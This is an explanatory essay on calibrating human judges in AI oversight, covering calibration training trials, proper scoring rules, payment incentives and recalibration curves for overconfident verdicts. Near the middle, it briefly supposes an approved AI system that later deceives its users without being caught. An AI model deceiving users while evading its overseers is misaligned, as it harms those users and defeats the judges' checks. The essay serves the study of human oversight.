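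Forecasters with three years of experience in the tournament were no better calibrated than those with one. Calibration also depended little on how expert people thought they were on a question, which is a reason not to choose judges by their self-rated expertise. The researchers put the most accurate 2% of forecasters from the first year into elite teams, and in the second year these forecasters were better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams. Selection and collaboration both contributed to that result.

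These forecasters were also unusual. Nearly two thirds had a postgraduate education, and most spent several hours a week on research. Moore and colleagues note that even those who worked alone without training were less overconfident than participants in most laboratory experiments, and they can't say exactly why. The same training may not produce the same results with busy contractors.

### Confidence that falls when it should rise

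A trial with intelligence analysts shows what can go wrong when a course assumes everyone is overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course includes repeated tests, with feedback on each answer and on overall calibration. It also teaches an "equivalent bet" exercise, in which people choose between winning a prize if their answer is right and winning it on a wheel that pays out with the probability they stated. They should lower their confidence if they prefer the wheel and raise it if they prefer to bet on their answer.

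The analysts answered two kinds of question about city populations. For some, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure, and these ranges were much too narrow before the course and better afterwards. For others, they judged whether one city was larger than another and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They were underconfident on these before the course and more so afterwards. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 76%, which could be chance, so their confidence must have fallen by more than that.

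The two kinds of question together suggest that the course mainly made the analysts less confident, whether or not they needed it. With only the first kind, the course would have looked like a great success. If the course had improved self-knowledge, confidence should have risen on the questions where the analysts were underconfident. Analysts who improved more on one kind of question also didn't tend to improve more on the other, although both kinds covered the same subject.

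There was no control group, so some of the changes could have come from taking the test twice. The second test usually came within a few days of the course, too soon to show whether the effects last. The results for the two-choice questions are averages over the whole scale, so the analysts may still have been overconfident when they said 99%. If so, they needed to be less confident at the top of the scale and more confident below it, which a general instruction to be less confident can't achieve. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in human debates.

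Kelly and Mandel think the content of the course may be responsible. The course covers overconfidence far more than underconfidence, and asks people to assume their answer is wrong and explain why. They recommend that organisations find out whether their experts are overconfident or underconfident before buying such a course.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Some people become well calibrated through their work. Gideon Keren found in 1987 that expert bridge players were good at predicting whether they would make a contract, meaning win the number of tricks they had committed to. Weather forecasters are also well calibrated when they predict rain, as are people who bet on horse races. Kelly and Mandel point out that all these people receive timely feedback on their judgements.

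Outcome feedback seems to work for bridge players and weather forecasters, even though it often fails in experiments. This may be because they make very similar judgements repeatedly for years, so even uncommon errors add up to a visible record. They also get unambiguous results quickly. A bridge contract succeeds or fails within minutes, and forecasters know by the next day whether it rained.

Experience reduces overconfidence much less without clear, timely feedback and practice with probability scales. Moore and colleagues cite Philip Tetlock's long-term study of political experts, who had plenty of knowledge and experience but lacked both. They were 12 points overconfident on average, and more than 20 points in long-term forecasts within their own field.

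Being well calibrated at work doesn't make someone well calibrated in general. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier findings, including Keren's, that the skill doesn't transfer easily between tasks. A reviewer whose "95%" is reliable for computer code may not be as reliable when judging an argument about biology.

### Seeing a cautious AI's probabilities

A judge might also learn calibration by watching how another judge uses probabilities. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) reports an experiment in which 300 people with no training in the subject looked at images of white blood cells and gave the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw an image-recognition model's prediction instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells without help, and better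 Brier scores gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

The model was right about 94% of the time, and the participants knew this. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious because it had learned from people's probability judgements. A second group saw probabilities recalibrated to match the model's accuracy, which were at least 90% or at most 10% for more than four fifths of the cells. A third group saw only the model's classification, "blast" or "non-blast", without a probability.

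Only the first group became better calibrated. The calibration penalty in their Brier scores fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' penalties hardly changed. At first, almost half the answers in every group were either 10% or lower or 90% or higher. This share fell below 40% among people who had seen the cautious probabilities and stayed about the same among the others.

The improvement came almost entirely from people lowering their general level of confidence to match the model's. All three groups became three or four points more accurate, and the first group's discrimination did not improve reliably more than the others'. The researchers also used a fitted curve to remove each person's general tendency to exaggerate, and found no sign that the first group had become better at deciding which cells deserved high confidence.

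The well-calibrated model was a poor example because it was much better at the task than the people watching it. A model that is right 94% of the time should usually be nearly certain, but a person who is right 70% of the time shouldn't be. In oversight, an AI system that honestly reports 99% confidence could likewise lead a judge to be just as sure of their own verdict, even though the judge is much less able to tell whether the claim is true.

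Cautious probabilities could therefore be useful in practice sessions, but they aren't necessarily best for real decisions. The paper cites evidence that people sometimes decide better when an AI's advice is more extreme. The researchers also reject secretly misreporting a model's confidence, and say that any altered display should be labelled. The main test came in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts. The calibration penalty used bands 20 points wide and grouped everything from 80% to 100% together, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people became more reliable at 95% or 99%.

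### Writing reasons against one's own answer

Another exercise requires judges to look for contrary evidence. In the first of Koriat and colleagues' two experiments, people answered ten two-choice questions in the usual way. They then answered ten more after listing every reason they could think of for and against each answer, spending about three minutes on each question. Average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7% and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, so overconfidence shrank from 9.1 points to 2.8. More than half of this reduction came from the rise in accuracy, which was not statistically significant by itself.

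The exercise helped least when people were nearly certain. Most of the remaining overconfidence was in answers they rated 90% or 100% likely to be right, although they chose 100% less often than before.

The second experiment tested a quicker version, in which people chose an answer and then wrote one or two reasons. Writing a reason against their choice reduced overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points and significantly improved calibration, while writing a reason for it made almost no difference. Writing one of each had no significant effect, perhaps because the contrary reason often only qualified the supporting one. Many people found it hard to argue against themselves, and the researchers excluded 11 of the 66 asked to do so because they wrote mostly supporting reasons.

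In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the reasons they listed for their chosen answer (a correlation of 0.56), but had no relationship with the strength of the reasons they listed against it. Koriat and colleagues suggest that looking for contrary reasons made people less confident in general, but that they still relied on supporting reasons to decide how confident to be in each answer. If so, a judge who writes down a devastating objection may lower their confidence no more than one who writes down a trivial one.

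Having judges list reasons against their answer is probably more useful in consultancy than in debate, where the opponent already supplies such reasons. In consultancy, judges often failed to draw out the key evidence. Before giving a high probability, a judge could write down what they would expect to find in the source if the consultant were wrong, and then ask about it. The judge's questions would then test the contrary reasons, which could change the verdict as well as the judge's general level of confidence.

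### A training schedule

These trials support the following order of training, though none of them tested the whole sequence or used AI arguments.

1. **Teach the task and the use of probabilities.** Judges study past arguments with known answers, including convincing arguments for false claims. About an hour of instruction covers how to estimate how often similar claims have been true, and how to recognise both over- and underconfidence.
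2. **Test the judges on about 200 new arguments.** Some should be easy, because underconfidence may not show up on hard ones. At ten minutes each, 200 arguments take more than 33 hours, so it makes sense to use short arguments and spread the test over several weeks.
3. **Show each judge their own record.** Five to ten minutes of individual discussion should cover each level of confidence, including where the judge could afford to be more confident. If a judge gives a quarter of the claims at least 90%, the record will contain about 50 such verdicts. That is enough to reveal a large problem but not to distinguish 98% accuracy from 99%, so the discussion should also include the pooled record of all the judges.
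4. **Add a check before near-certain verdicts.** Judges who want to go above 95% first write reasons for and against both answers. They then return to the argument at least once before the verdict becomes final.
5. **Test the judges again after a few months, without feedback.** The number of near-certain verdicts should not be the only thing that has fallen. Their error rate should have fallen too, discrimination should be no worse, and judges should not have become underconfident on easy claims.
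6. **Repeat the test when the work changes.** A new subject or a new kind of argument needs a new record.

The third step has direct support from two trials, but it mostly leads people to give extreme probabilities less often. Only the tournament training clearly improved both calibration and discrimination, and even with that training, forecasts of 100% remained unreliable. Organisations should therefore expect training to reduce the number of confident errors more than it reduces the error rate among the remaining confident verdicts.

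All of this can still work when the right answer isn't known for some months. Questions in the forecasting tournament stayed open for 114 days on average. An organisation can save each verdict with its date and stated probability, then add it to the judge's record once the answer is known.

If judges reject an AI system as unsafe and nobody uses it, they won't find out whether they were right. If they approve a system that later deceives its users without being caught, the mistake will count as a success. Judges then get reliable feedback only on the cases that somebody could check, which may be the easier ones.

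Judges could instead practice on other claims with known answers, but this depends on the kind of transfer that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff did not find between general-knowledge questions and other material. Judges also can't build up a record from the decisions themselves if these are rare. Someone who gives five verdicts of 99% a year would need about 60 years to collect the 299 needed to support that number, even if all of them were right.

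## Whether scoring rules and payment make judges more careful at the extremes

Even after training, judges who say 99% are wrong too often, perhaps because most of them lose nothing when they are wrong. An organisation can give them a stake in being right by scoring verdicts against an answer key and basing pay or rankings on the scores. But some scoring rules reward exaggeration. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, paid people to predict which words on a list they would later remember. A prediction of 100% earned 5 cents if the person remembered the word and lost 5 cents if not. A prediction of 50% earned nothing, and payments changed linearly in between. Under this scheme, someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of remembering a word earns 0.2 cents on average by saying 60%, but 1 cent by saying 100%.

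### Two scores that reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, nobody can expect to gain by misstating a belief. The two best-known examples are the Brier (or quadratic) score and the logarithmic score. Let $p$ be the stated probability that a claim is true. The Brier cost is $(1-p)^2$ if the claim is true and $p^2$ if it is false. The logarithmic cost is $-\ln p$ if the claim is true and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it is false. Lower is better for both. (Some authors add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the Brier figures given here.)

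Suppose the judge believes the claim has a probability $q$ of being true. The expected Brier cost of stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The judge's report $p$ doesn't affect $q(1-q)$, and the other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero only when $p=q$. Misstating $q$ therefore adds the square of the error to the expected penalty.

The expected logarithmic cost is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Raising $p$ a little reduces the first part at a rate of $q/p$ and increases the second at a rate of $(1-q)/(1-p)$. These rates are equal only when $p=q$, so honesty is again cheapest. The extra cost of stating something else is

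$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

### What overstatement costs near certainty

The same formulas give the cost of overconfidence if $q$ stands for how often the judge is actually right. The next table does this for a judge who is right 90% of the time. Its logarithmic costs are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms produce. (One nat is about 1.44 of the base-2 points that the New York debate judges lost.)

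| Stated probability | Extra Brier cost | Extra logarithmic cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| 99% | 0.0081 | 0.14 |
| 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.0100 | unlimited |

A judge who honestly reports 90% has an average penalty of 0.09 under the Brier score and 0.33 under the logarithmic score. Reporting 99.9% instead raises the Brier penalty by about a tenth and the logarithmic penalty to 0.69, which is what the judge would get by reporting 50% every time. Most of the Brier increase has already occurred at 99%, whereas going from 99% to 99.9% more than doubles the logarithmic increase.

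The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. A judge who is right 99% of the time but says 90% has an expected penalty 0.07 nats higher than if they had reported their true accuracy. This extra penalty is half that of a judge who is right 90% of the time but says 99%. Under the Brier score, the extra penalty is 0.0081 for both judges.

### The drawbacks of a heavy penalty

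Logarithmic losses have no upper limit. A single wrong verdict at 99.9% adds as much loss as ten verdicts at 50%, and a wrong verdict at 100% makes the average loss infinite. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, points out that one or two terrible predictions can therefore determine how forecasters rank. He also speculates that people who have had a few huge losses become too afraid to state high probabilities at all.

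Luck therefore has a large effect on a judge's average logarithmic score. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives 100 verdicts at 99% has a 37% chance of making no errors, for an average penalty of 0.01, and a 26% chance of making two or more, for an average penalty of at least 0.10. The logarithmic score still detects over-extremity better than the Brier score. If two judges are both right 90% of the time, but one says 90% and the other says 99%, the expected gap between their average scores over 300 verdicts each is 1.6 standard errors under the logarithmic score and only 0.4 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score's larger penalty for confident errors adds noise, but it increases the difference between the judges by more.

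Paying judges creates another problem, because the proofs that scoring rules reward honest reports assume that people care only about their average earnings, and many people will give up some of those earnings to avoid a bad outcome. Suppose a judge is paid $10 minus $10 times their Brier score, and values money by its square root, so that $4 is worth twice as much to them as $1. Their best report is 83% if they believe a claim at 90%, and 96% if they believe it at 99%. An overconfident judge may therefore look well calibrated only because their dislike of risk offsets their overconfidence.

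*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) describes a way to pay people so that their attitude to risk doesn't distort the probabilities they report. The score determines their chance of winning a fixed prize instead of the amount of money they receive. Because they either win the prize or don't, cautious people and risk-takers both do best by maximising their chance of winning, which they do by reporting the probability they actually believe.

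### Reports that drift towards the middle

In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested whether people report honestly under this rule. The computer chose a red or a blue urn, and students at the University of Pittsburgh gave the probability that it was red. The researchers had already told them this probability, for example an 8-in-10 chance, so they only had to repeat it. A student who reported $p$ won $8 with probability $1-(1-p)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-p^2$ if it was blue.

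All the students learned that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report. When the true probability was 20%, 30%, 70% or 80%, this group misreported it 52.8% of the time, compared with 20.3% for a group who saw no numbers. Most of the difference came from reports that were too close to 50%. A third group saw their chances of winning only after each round. At first they misreported as rarely as the group without numbers, but they misreported more often as they learned how the payments worked.

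The students' attitudes to risk didn't predict who misreported. Some explained that reporting 50% guaranteed them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Misreporting also costs very little, since a report ten points off lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, worth 8 cents. Danz and colleagues give the example of someone who believes 99% but reports 89%. This raises their chance of winning from 2% to 21% if the unlikely urn is the right one, and lowers it only from 99.99% to 98.79% if the likely urn is.

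This was an example rather than a result, because the probabilities the students had to repeat went no higher than 80%. Later in each round, students saw two balls drawn from the urn, one at a time, and gave a new probability after each. When a ball proved which urn it was, they usually reported 0% or 100%, as they should have. That suggests a limit to the drift, because people who see no way of being wrong have no reason to insure against it, and overconfident judges often see none.

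A drift towards 50% could also hide overconfidence in measurements. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study which had found that men were more overconfident than women about their performance in a competition. The difference appeared again when participants didn't see the exact incentives, but not when they did. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the data from the urn experiments for *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* and confirmed the drift.

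Some evidence also favours these rules. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proper rules produced better reports than improper ones, and paying people produced better reports than asking without payment. They also cite evidence that the binarized rule does better than paying by the Brier score. But a more recent online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, found that elaborate incentives don't always produce better data than an unpaid question.

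### An honest report of a mistaken belief

Even a perfect scoring rule only makes people report what they believe, whether or not the belief is accurate. A judge who believes 99% expects a logarithmic penalty of 0.06 for saying 99% and 0.13 for saying 90%, so they have reason to say 99%. If the judge is really right 90% of the time, the average penalty for saying 99% will be 0.47, but they can't see this when they enter the number.

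Scores could still improve beliefs because judges might learn from them afterwards, or might think harder beforehand when something is at stake. The evidence on learning is discouraging, as New York's debate judges stayed overconfident under a logarithmic score whose penalties they could see in advance. The most direct test of payment is *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting* (Fischer, 1982). People forecast the first-year grades of 40 other students, with pay based on a truncated logarithmic score, and the results were mixed.

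People in the 1977 experiments on certainty accepted real bets that would lose them money on average, so having money at stake didn't make them doubt their answers. But those stakes were small. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested much larger ones with 1,236 students in Nairobi, who answered problems that often mislead people, such as estimating the chance of cancer after a positive test. Some could win a bonus of about $1.30 for a correct answer, and others about $130, which was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

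Students spent about 40% longer on each question when offered the larger bonus. Yet the error rate fell significantly in only one of the six tasks, a pair of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Between 40% and 90% of answers were still wrong, depending on the task. The students' stated confidence was almost the same whatever the bonus. Researchers the team asked for predictions had expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25% on average.

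One of the tasks resembles the work of a judge. A friend who may be lying makes a claim about a deck of cards, and the student must turn over only the cards that could show whether it is true. Across all levels of payment, students chose the right cards 14% of the time in the abstract version and 57% in a version about checking drinkers' ages. The familiar setting helped far more than money did. The experiment paid for right answers and didn't test calibration, so it is only indirect evidence about judges' probabilities. But if overconfidence comes from a reasoning step that people don't notice, they may spend extra effort rechecking the steps they do notice.

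### Gains that raise confidence and losses that lower it

Payment can even make overconfidence worse. In *Two sides of the same coin* (Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues, 2018), people looked briefly at two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. After choosing, they learned whether they could win a euro, lose a euro, or neither, and then stated their confidence, from 50% to 100%. The payment worked like the equivalent bet in the analysts' training course. The computer drew a random percentage, and if it was higher than the person's confidence, the person played a lottery with that chance of success. Otherwise, the result depended on whether their answer was right. Reporting confidence honestly gives the best chance of winning the euro, or of not losing it, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

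Confidence was about two percentage points higher when people had nothing at stake than when they could lose money, and about two points higher again when they could win money. Accuracy didn't change, because people had already chosen. They were overconfident anyway, so the chance to win money worsened their calibration and the risk of losing money improved it. The shift was the same whether the difference between the patches was clear or subtle. It also appeared in a second experiment where payment didn't depend on stated confidence, so misunderstanding the payment rule can't fully explain it.

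However, the first two experiments also found that people's confidence discriminated better between their right and wrong answers when money depended on it than when nothing was at stake. Two further experiments found no extra benefit from larger stakes, and Bröder and colleagues report that a later study with the same task didn't reproduce the improvement.

In Bröder and colleagues' own work, paying people made them substantially overconfident about which words they would remember. The payment scheme was linear, which rewards exaggeration, so the overconfidence may not be due to money itself. Bröder and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hasselhorn and colleagues in which people predicted how many words they would recall. There, people competing for a bonus predicted more accurately. They were underconfident by 15%, compared with 22% for the others. This may not reflect better self-knowledge,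 because people can make a memory prediction come true by trying harder or by giving up. Judges can't change whether a claim is true, but they could similarly influence their results if they were free to choose which claims to judge.

The result in *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* (Salem-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is more reassuring for judges of AI arguments. Payment may therefore bias a judge who states a probability for somebody else's claim, without first picking an answer, less than it biased Lebreton and colleagues' participants.

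Using the fear of loss against overconfidence, for instance by giving judges a bonus in advance and deducting from it for errors, would have the same drawbacks as training that simply makes judges less confident.

### A score for learners

Greenberg designed the Practical scoring rule to make the logarithmic score easier to learn from. He developed it for an online program in which people answer thousands of questions and see a score after each. In his tests, people found it confusing to lose points for a right answer or gain them for a wrong one, as can happen under the usual versions of these scores. They also expected to score zero for saying 50%.

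The Practical rule meets these expectations. It subtracts the score for a pure guess, so right answers never lose points and wrong answers never gain them. It also stretches the scale so that the best possible score is 10, and doesn't let anyone state more than 99%. For a question with two answers, the score is

$$10\times\frac{\ln(2p)}{\ln 1.98}\ \text{ if right},\qquad 10\times\frac{\ln(2(1-p))}{\ln 1.98}\ \text{ if wrong},$$

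where $p$ is the person's confidence in the answer they chose.

| Confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 5.9 | −10.1 |
| 90% | 8.6 | −23.6 |
| 95% | 9.4 | −33.7 |
| 99% | 10 | −57.3 |

A judge who goes from 90% to 99% gains 1.4 points if the answer is right and loses another 33.7 if it is wrong. The change is worthwhile only if the chance of error is below about 4%, and this threshold is an easy way to explain to judges what 99% commits them to.

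For two-answer questions, the Practical rule is the logarithmic score in different units, so it provides the same incentives up to 99%. It doesn't allow answers above 99%, so it gives people no incentive to distinguish between higher degrees of certainty, such as 99% and 99.9%. Greenberg accepted this limit because people have trouble grasping such small differences and would need an unrealistic amount of practice to become calibrated at one error in a thousand. He also hoped that people would learn faster from scores they could understand at a glance, but in Martin and Mandel's two experiments, feedback using the Practical rule didn't improve calibration.

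### Putting more weight on the top of the scale

If confident errors matter most, an organisation could design a score that concentrates on them. Greenberg gives a recipe for making a proper score, with higher values better, out of any smooth convex function $f$:

$$S(p,\text{true})=f(p)+(1-p)f'(p),\qquad S(p,\text{false})=f(p)-p\,f'(p).$$

The second derivative $f''(t)$ works as a weight at each probability $t$. When a judge is right with frequency $q$ but states a higher probability $p$, the expected loss is

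$$\int_q^p (t-q)\,f''(t)\,dt.$$

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ so much near certainty because the Brier score's weight is 2 everywhere, while the logarithmic score's weight is $1/(t(1-t))$. That weight is 4 at 50%, about 100 at 99% and about 1,000 at 99.9%.

An organisation can also strengthen the incentive for honesty around the threshold where it acts. Suppose it acts on verdicts of 95% or more. It could pay judges by the Brier score, at a dollar per unit, and add a bet: anyone who states at least 95% gains 5 cents if right and loses 95 cents if wrong. A judge who believes $q$ expects to gain $q-0.95$ dollars from the bet, so it is worth taking only if $q$ is above 95%. The sum of two proper scores is also proper, so judges still maximise their expected pay by stating what they believe. If a judge says 99% but is right 90% of the time, the bet raises the average loss from overstatement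 from 0.8 to 5.8 cents per verdict. No judge can lose more than two dollars on a single verdict.

The disadvantage is a sudden jump at 95%. A nervous judge who believes 96% might say 94% to avoid the bet, giving up only a cent on average. A judge who wrongly believes 99% will take the bet willingly, like the people who accepted bets in 1977. Extra weight increases the penalty for confident errors, but none of these experiments shows that it makes people notice those errors sooner.

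### What to pay for, and how to limit losses

Payment is most useful for removing reasons to misreport. Judges have an incentive to say 99% if their company pays them for each case they settle or admires those who sound decisive. An hourly wage removes the first incentive, and a modest bonus based on a proper scoring rule can counteract the second. If judges have no reason to exaggerate, an hourly wage and a plain request for their honest opinion may work about as well as a bonus.

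The bonus should depend on how judges score on test claims with known answers, mixed in with the real work so that judges can't recognise them. Someone other than the judges should choose these claims. The organisation should average scores over several hundred verdicts, because a bonus based on a few dozen mostly rewards luck. It shouldn't pay for low calibration error alone, because a judge can achieve that without being able to tell true claims from false ones.

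The safest way to limit judges' losses is to limit the probabilities they can state. If the highest level is 99.9%, a judge can lose at most 6.9 nats on a verdict. Capping the losses themselves is a mistake because it can reward judges for overstating their confidence. If the cap is 3 nats, the loss for a wrong verdict at 95%, a judge who believes 90% expects to lose 0.33 nats by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%. A bonus that can't fall below zero creates the same problem for a judge who has already lost it all, so the starting amount should be large enough that this rarely happens.

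Danz and colleagues' results also suggest not displaying the payoff for every possible answer. It's better to tell judges, truthfully, that honest probabilities give the best expected score, and to give the formula to anyone who asks. One of the 60 students who weren't shown the payoffs asked for them. Judges still need to see their record of errors at each level of confidence, but they don't need to see what each verdict earned.

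### When there is no answer key

For many of the claims that matter most in oversight, nobody has an answer key, and it is tempting to score judges against a second judge or a panel. A proper score then rewards judges for predicting the other person's verdict. Suppose the second judge is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. A first judge who believes a claim at 99% should expect the second to accept it with probability

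$$0.99\times0.90+0.01\times0.10=0.892,$$

so their best report is 89%.

The incentive is much worse when the first judge knows something the second doesn't. A judge might find a subtle flaw in an argument and give the claim a 5% chance of being true. If the judge expects nine out of ten colleagues to miss the flaw and accept the claim, reporting about 90% gives the best expected score. The organisation would then be paying the judge to hide the flaw, and the increased agreement between judges would look like evidence that they were right.

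Where there is no answer key, the organisation should therefore pay judges for their time and treat disagreement between them as a reason to investigate, without fining either one. It can still pay by score for a sample of real verdicts if somebody with much better information checks them, for example by running the code or reading the whole source. It should choose the sample at random after the judges have submitted their verdicts. If verdicts of 99% are more likely to be checked than others, judges could reduce their chance of being checked by saying 95%. The organisation can remove this incentive by dividing each score by the chance that the verdict would be checked. If it checks half of the 99% verdicts and a tenth of the rest, it should multiply their scores by two and ten respectively.

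## Adjusting one judge's stated probability and deciding whether to act on it

Neither training nor payment reliably fixes overconfidence near certainty, but an organisation can recalibrate a judge's stated probability by replacing it with one based on the judge's past record. If 91% of the claims that a judge rated at 99% have turned out true, the organisation treats the judge's next "99%" as 91%.

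### The correction curve

Correcting each level of confidence separately would take many verdicts at every level. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, instead use a curve with only two adjustable numbers, which is a straight line on the log-odds scale. If $p$ is the stated probability and $q$ the corrected one, then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

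The slope $a$ corrects probabilities that are too extreme. A slope of 1 changes nothing, and a slope between 0 and 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. The constant $b$ raises all the probabilities if the judge believes too few claims, or lowers them if the judge believes too many. When $b$ is zero, the corrected odds are the stated odds raised to the power $a$. At $a = 0.5$ this is the square root, so odds of 99 to 1 (99%) become about 10 to 1 (91%).

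| Stated probability | Corrected, a = 0.5 | Corrected, a = 0.29 | Corrected, a = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 63% | 58% | 65% |
| 90% | 75% | 65% | 77% |
| 95% | 81% | 70% | 83% |
| 99% | 91% | 79% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 88% | 98% |

The last two slopes come from *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the experiment in which novices judged blood cells. The average slope in the group that saw the model's cautious probabilities rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Even after this training, "99%" from a typical member of the group corresponded to a calibrated probability of only about 93%.

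Adjusting the constant $b$ can also correct for a different mix of true and false claims. Suppose an organisation fits the curve on test claims of which half are false, but four fifths of the claims in its real work are false. Before anyone judges a claim, the odds that it is true are then 1 to 4 instead of even. If judges respond to true claims and to false ones as they did in the test, the corrected odds should be a quarter of what they were, so the organisation should lower $b$ by ln 4, or about 1.4. With a slope of 0.5, a stated probability of 99% then becomes 71% instead of 91%.

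As long as $a$ is positive, the correction keeps a judge's claims in the same order. Guthrie and Franck note that the standard measure of discrimination, the chance that a true claim gets a higher probability than a false one, therefore stays the same. For example, a judge who gives 99% to sound and unsound arguments alike will have 91% recorded for both.

### Fitting the curve

To fit the curve, the organisation needs the judge's verdicts on claims with known answers. It then chooses $a$ and $b$ to maximise a product in which each true claim contributes its corrected probability and each false claim contributes one minus its corrected probability. This is a form of logistic regression, which standard statistical software can do. A stated 100% has infinite log-odds, so somebody has to replace it with a number such as 99.9%. The replacement chosen affects the slope, which is another reason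 to leave 100% off the judge's scale.

The curve is least certain at the extremes. Suppose a judge's true slope is 0.5, and the organisation has 120 verdicts spread evenly over 60%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 99%. The fitted slope will usually fall between about 0.3 and 0.7. A stated 60% then becomes something between 53% and 57%, which hardly matters, but a stated 99% becomes something between 80% and 96%. At 99.9%, a level the judge never used in the test, the curve could imply anywhere from 8 to 112 errors per thousand.

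A judge's record can be consistent with very different corrections, as Guthrie and Franck's example of an ice hockey forecaster shows. One set of corrected forecasts ran from 26% to 78% and had a 99% chance of being calibrated, according to their Bayesian test. Stretching the forecasts to run from 10% to 91% lowered that chance only to 95%. They recommend such stretching to people who need bolder forecasts, but an overseer who might approve something dangerous should prefer the more cautious correction. *BRcal* (2024), an R package, does the fitting and the test. The test's approximation gives reasonable results with samples as small as 30, but 30 verdicts will include few at 99%.

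A larger problem is that the true relationship may not be a straight line. In the 1977 experiments on certainty, people were well calibrated up to odds of about 3 to 1. A line fitted to those answers alone would have had a slope near 1 and left a stated 99% unchanged, even though such answers were right only 73% of the time. A curve fitted mostly to answers in the middle of the scale is therefore weak evidence about answers at the top.

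### When a cap is safer

A cap lowers every probability above a chosen level to that level and leaves the rest unchanged. It suits judges who are overconfident only near certainty, like the judges in the human debates in New York.

A cap also makes sense when higher confidence no longer means higher accuracy, as happened above 95% in the forecasting tournament. A cap at 90% lowers both 95% and 100% to 90%, whereas a curve with a positive slope always adjusts 100% to a higher probability than 95%.

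Suppose the judge stated 99% confidence in 24 of 120 test verdicts and got two of those 24 wrong. That is 92% accuracy, but the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 2% to 26%. With so little evidence, 90% would be a reasonable cap on the judge's stated probability, and a longer record could justify raising it.

Capping a judge's stated probabilities discards any real difference between the verdicts above the cap. A judge may well be right more often when stating 99% than when stating 95%, and nobody using the capped numbers would know. The organisation should therefore let judges use the whole scale, store the probabilities they state, and apply the cap afterwards.

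### When judges know about the correction

Judges who learn that their 99% will count as 91% may start to inflate their numbers. With a slope of 0.5, a judge who wants a claim to count as 99% must state odds of 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1, which is about 99.99%. Paying judges by a proper scoring rule applied to the corrected probability would reward this inflation. The rule should be applied to the stated probability instead, so that judges expect to earn the most by stating what they believe.

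That doesn't help with a judge who cares more about getting a system approved than about the bonus. Offering a short list of probability levels that stops at 99% or 99.9% limits how much such a judge can inflate the probability. If the organisation uses one curve for all judges, inflation by some will also flatten the curve for the honest ones, so it should fit a separate curve for each judge once it has enough verdicts. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that measuring one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgements or more.

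An old curve can also overcorrect a judge who has improved. If the organisation had fitted its curve to the blood-cell novices before their training and kept using it, it would have read their later "99%" as 79% instead of 93%. It should refit the curve after any training. Training partly duplicates recalibration. If a judge learns only to shrink every probability by the same rule, the refitted curve gives the same corrected values as before, so the training adds nothing.

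### The chance that the argument is flawed

Recalibration needs a record, and there may not be one for a rare decision such as whether to approve a new kind of system. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a correction that doesn't need one. They studied scientific reports that give tiny probabilities of catastrophe, and argue that such a report really gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its argument is sound. The same reasoning applies to probabilities close to 100%:

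$$P(\text{true}) = P(\text{true}\mid\text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(\text{true}\mid\text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose a judge would be 99.9% sure of a claim if the argument for it were sound, sees a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and would give the claim 50% if there were one. The result is

$$0.999 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.974.$$

The judge should say 97.4%. This could rise only to 97.5% even if the argument, assuming it were sound, proved the claim beyond doubt. To reach 99%, the judge would have to reduce the chance of a flaw below 2%.

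Ord and colleagues' main example is the physics of particle colliders. An influential safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory put the yearly chance of producing a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, more than a million times the risk it calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a risk analysis for the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of even smaller probabilities, below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low.

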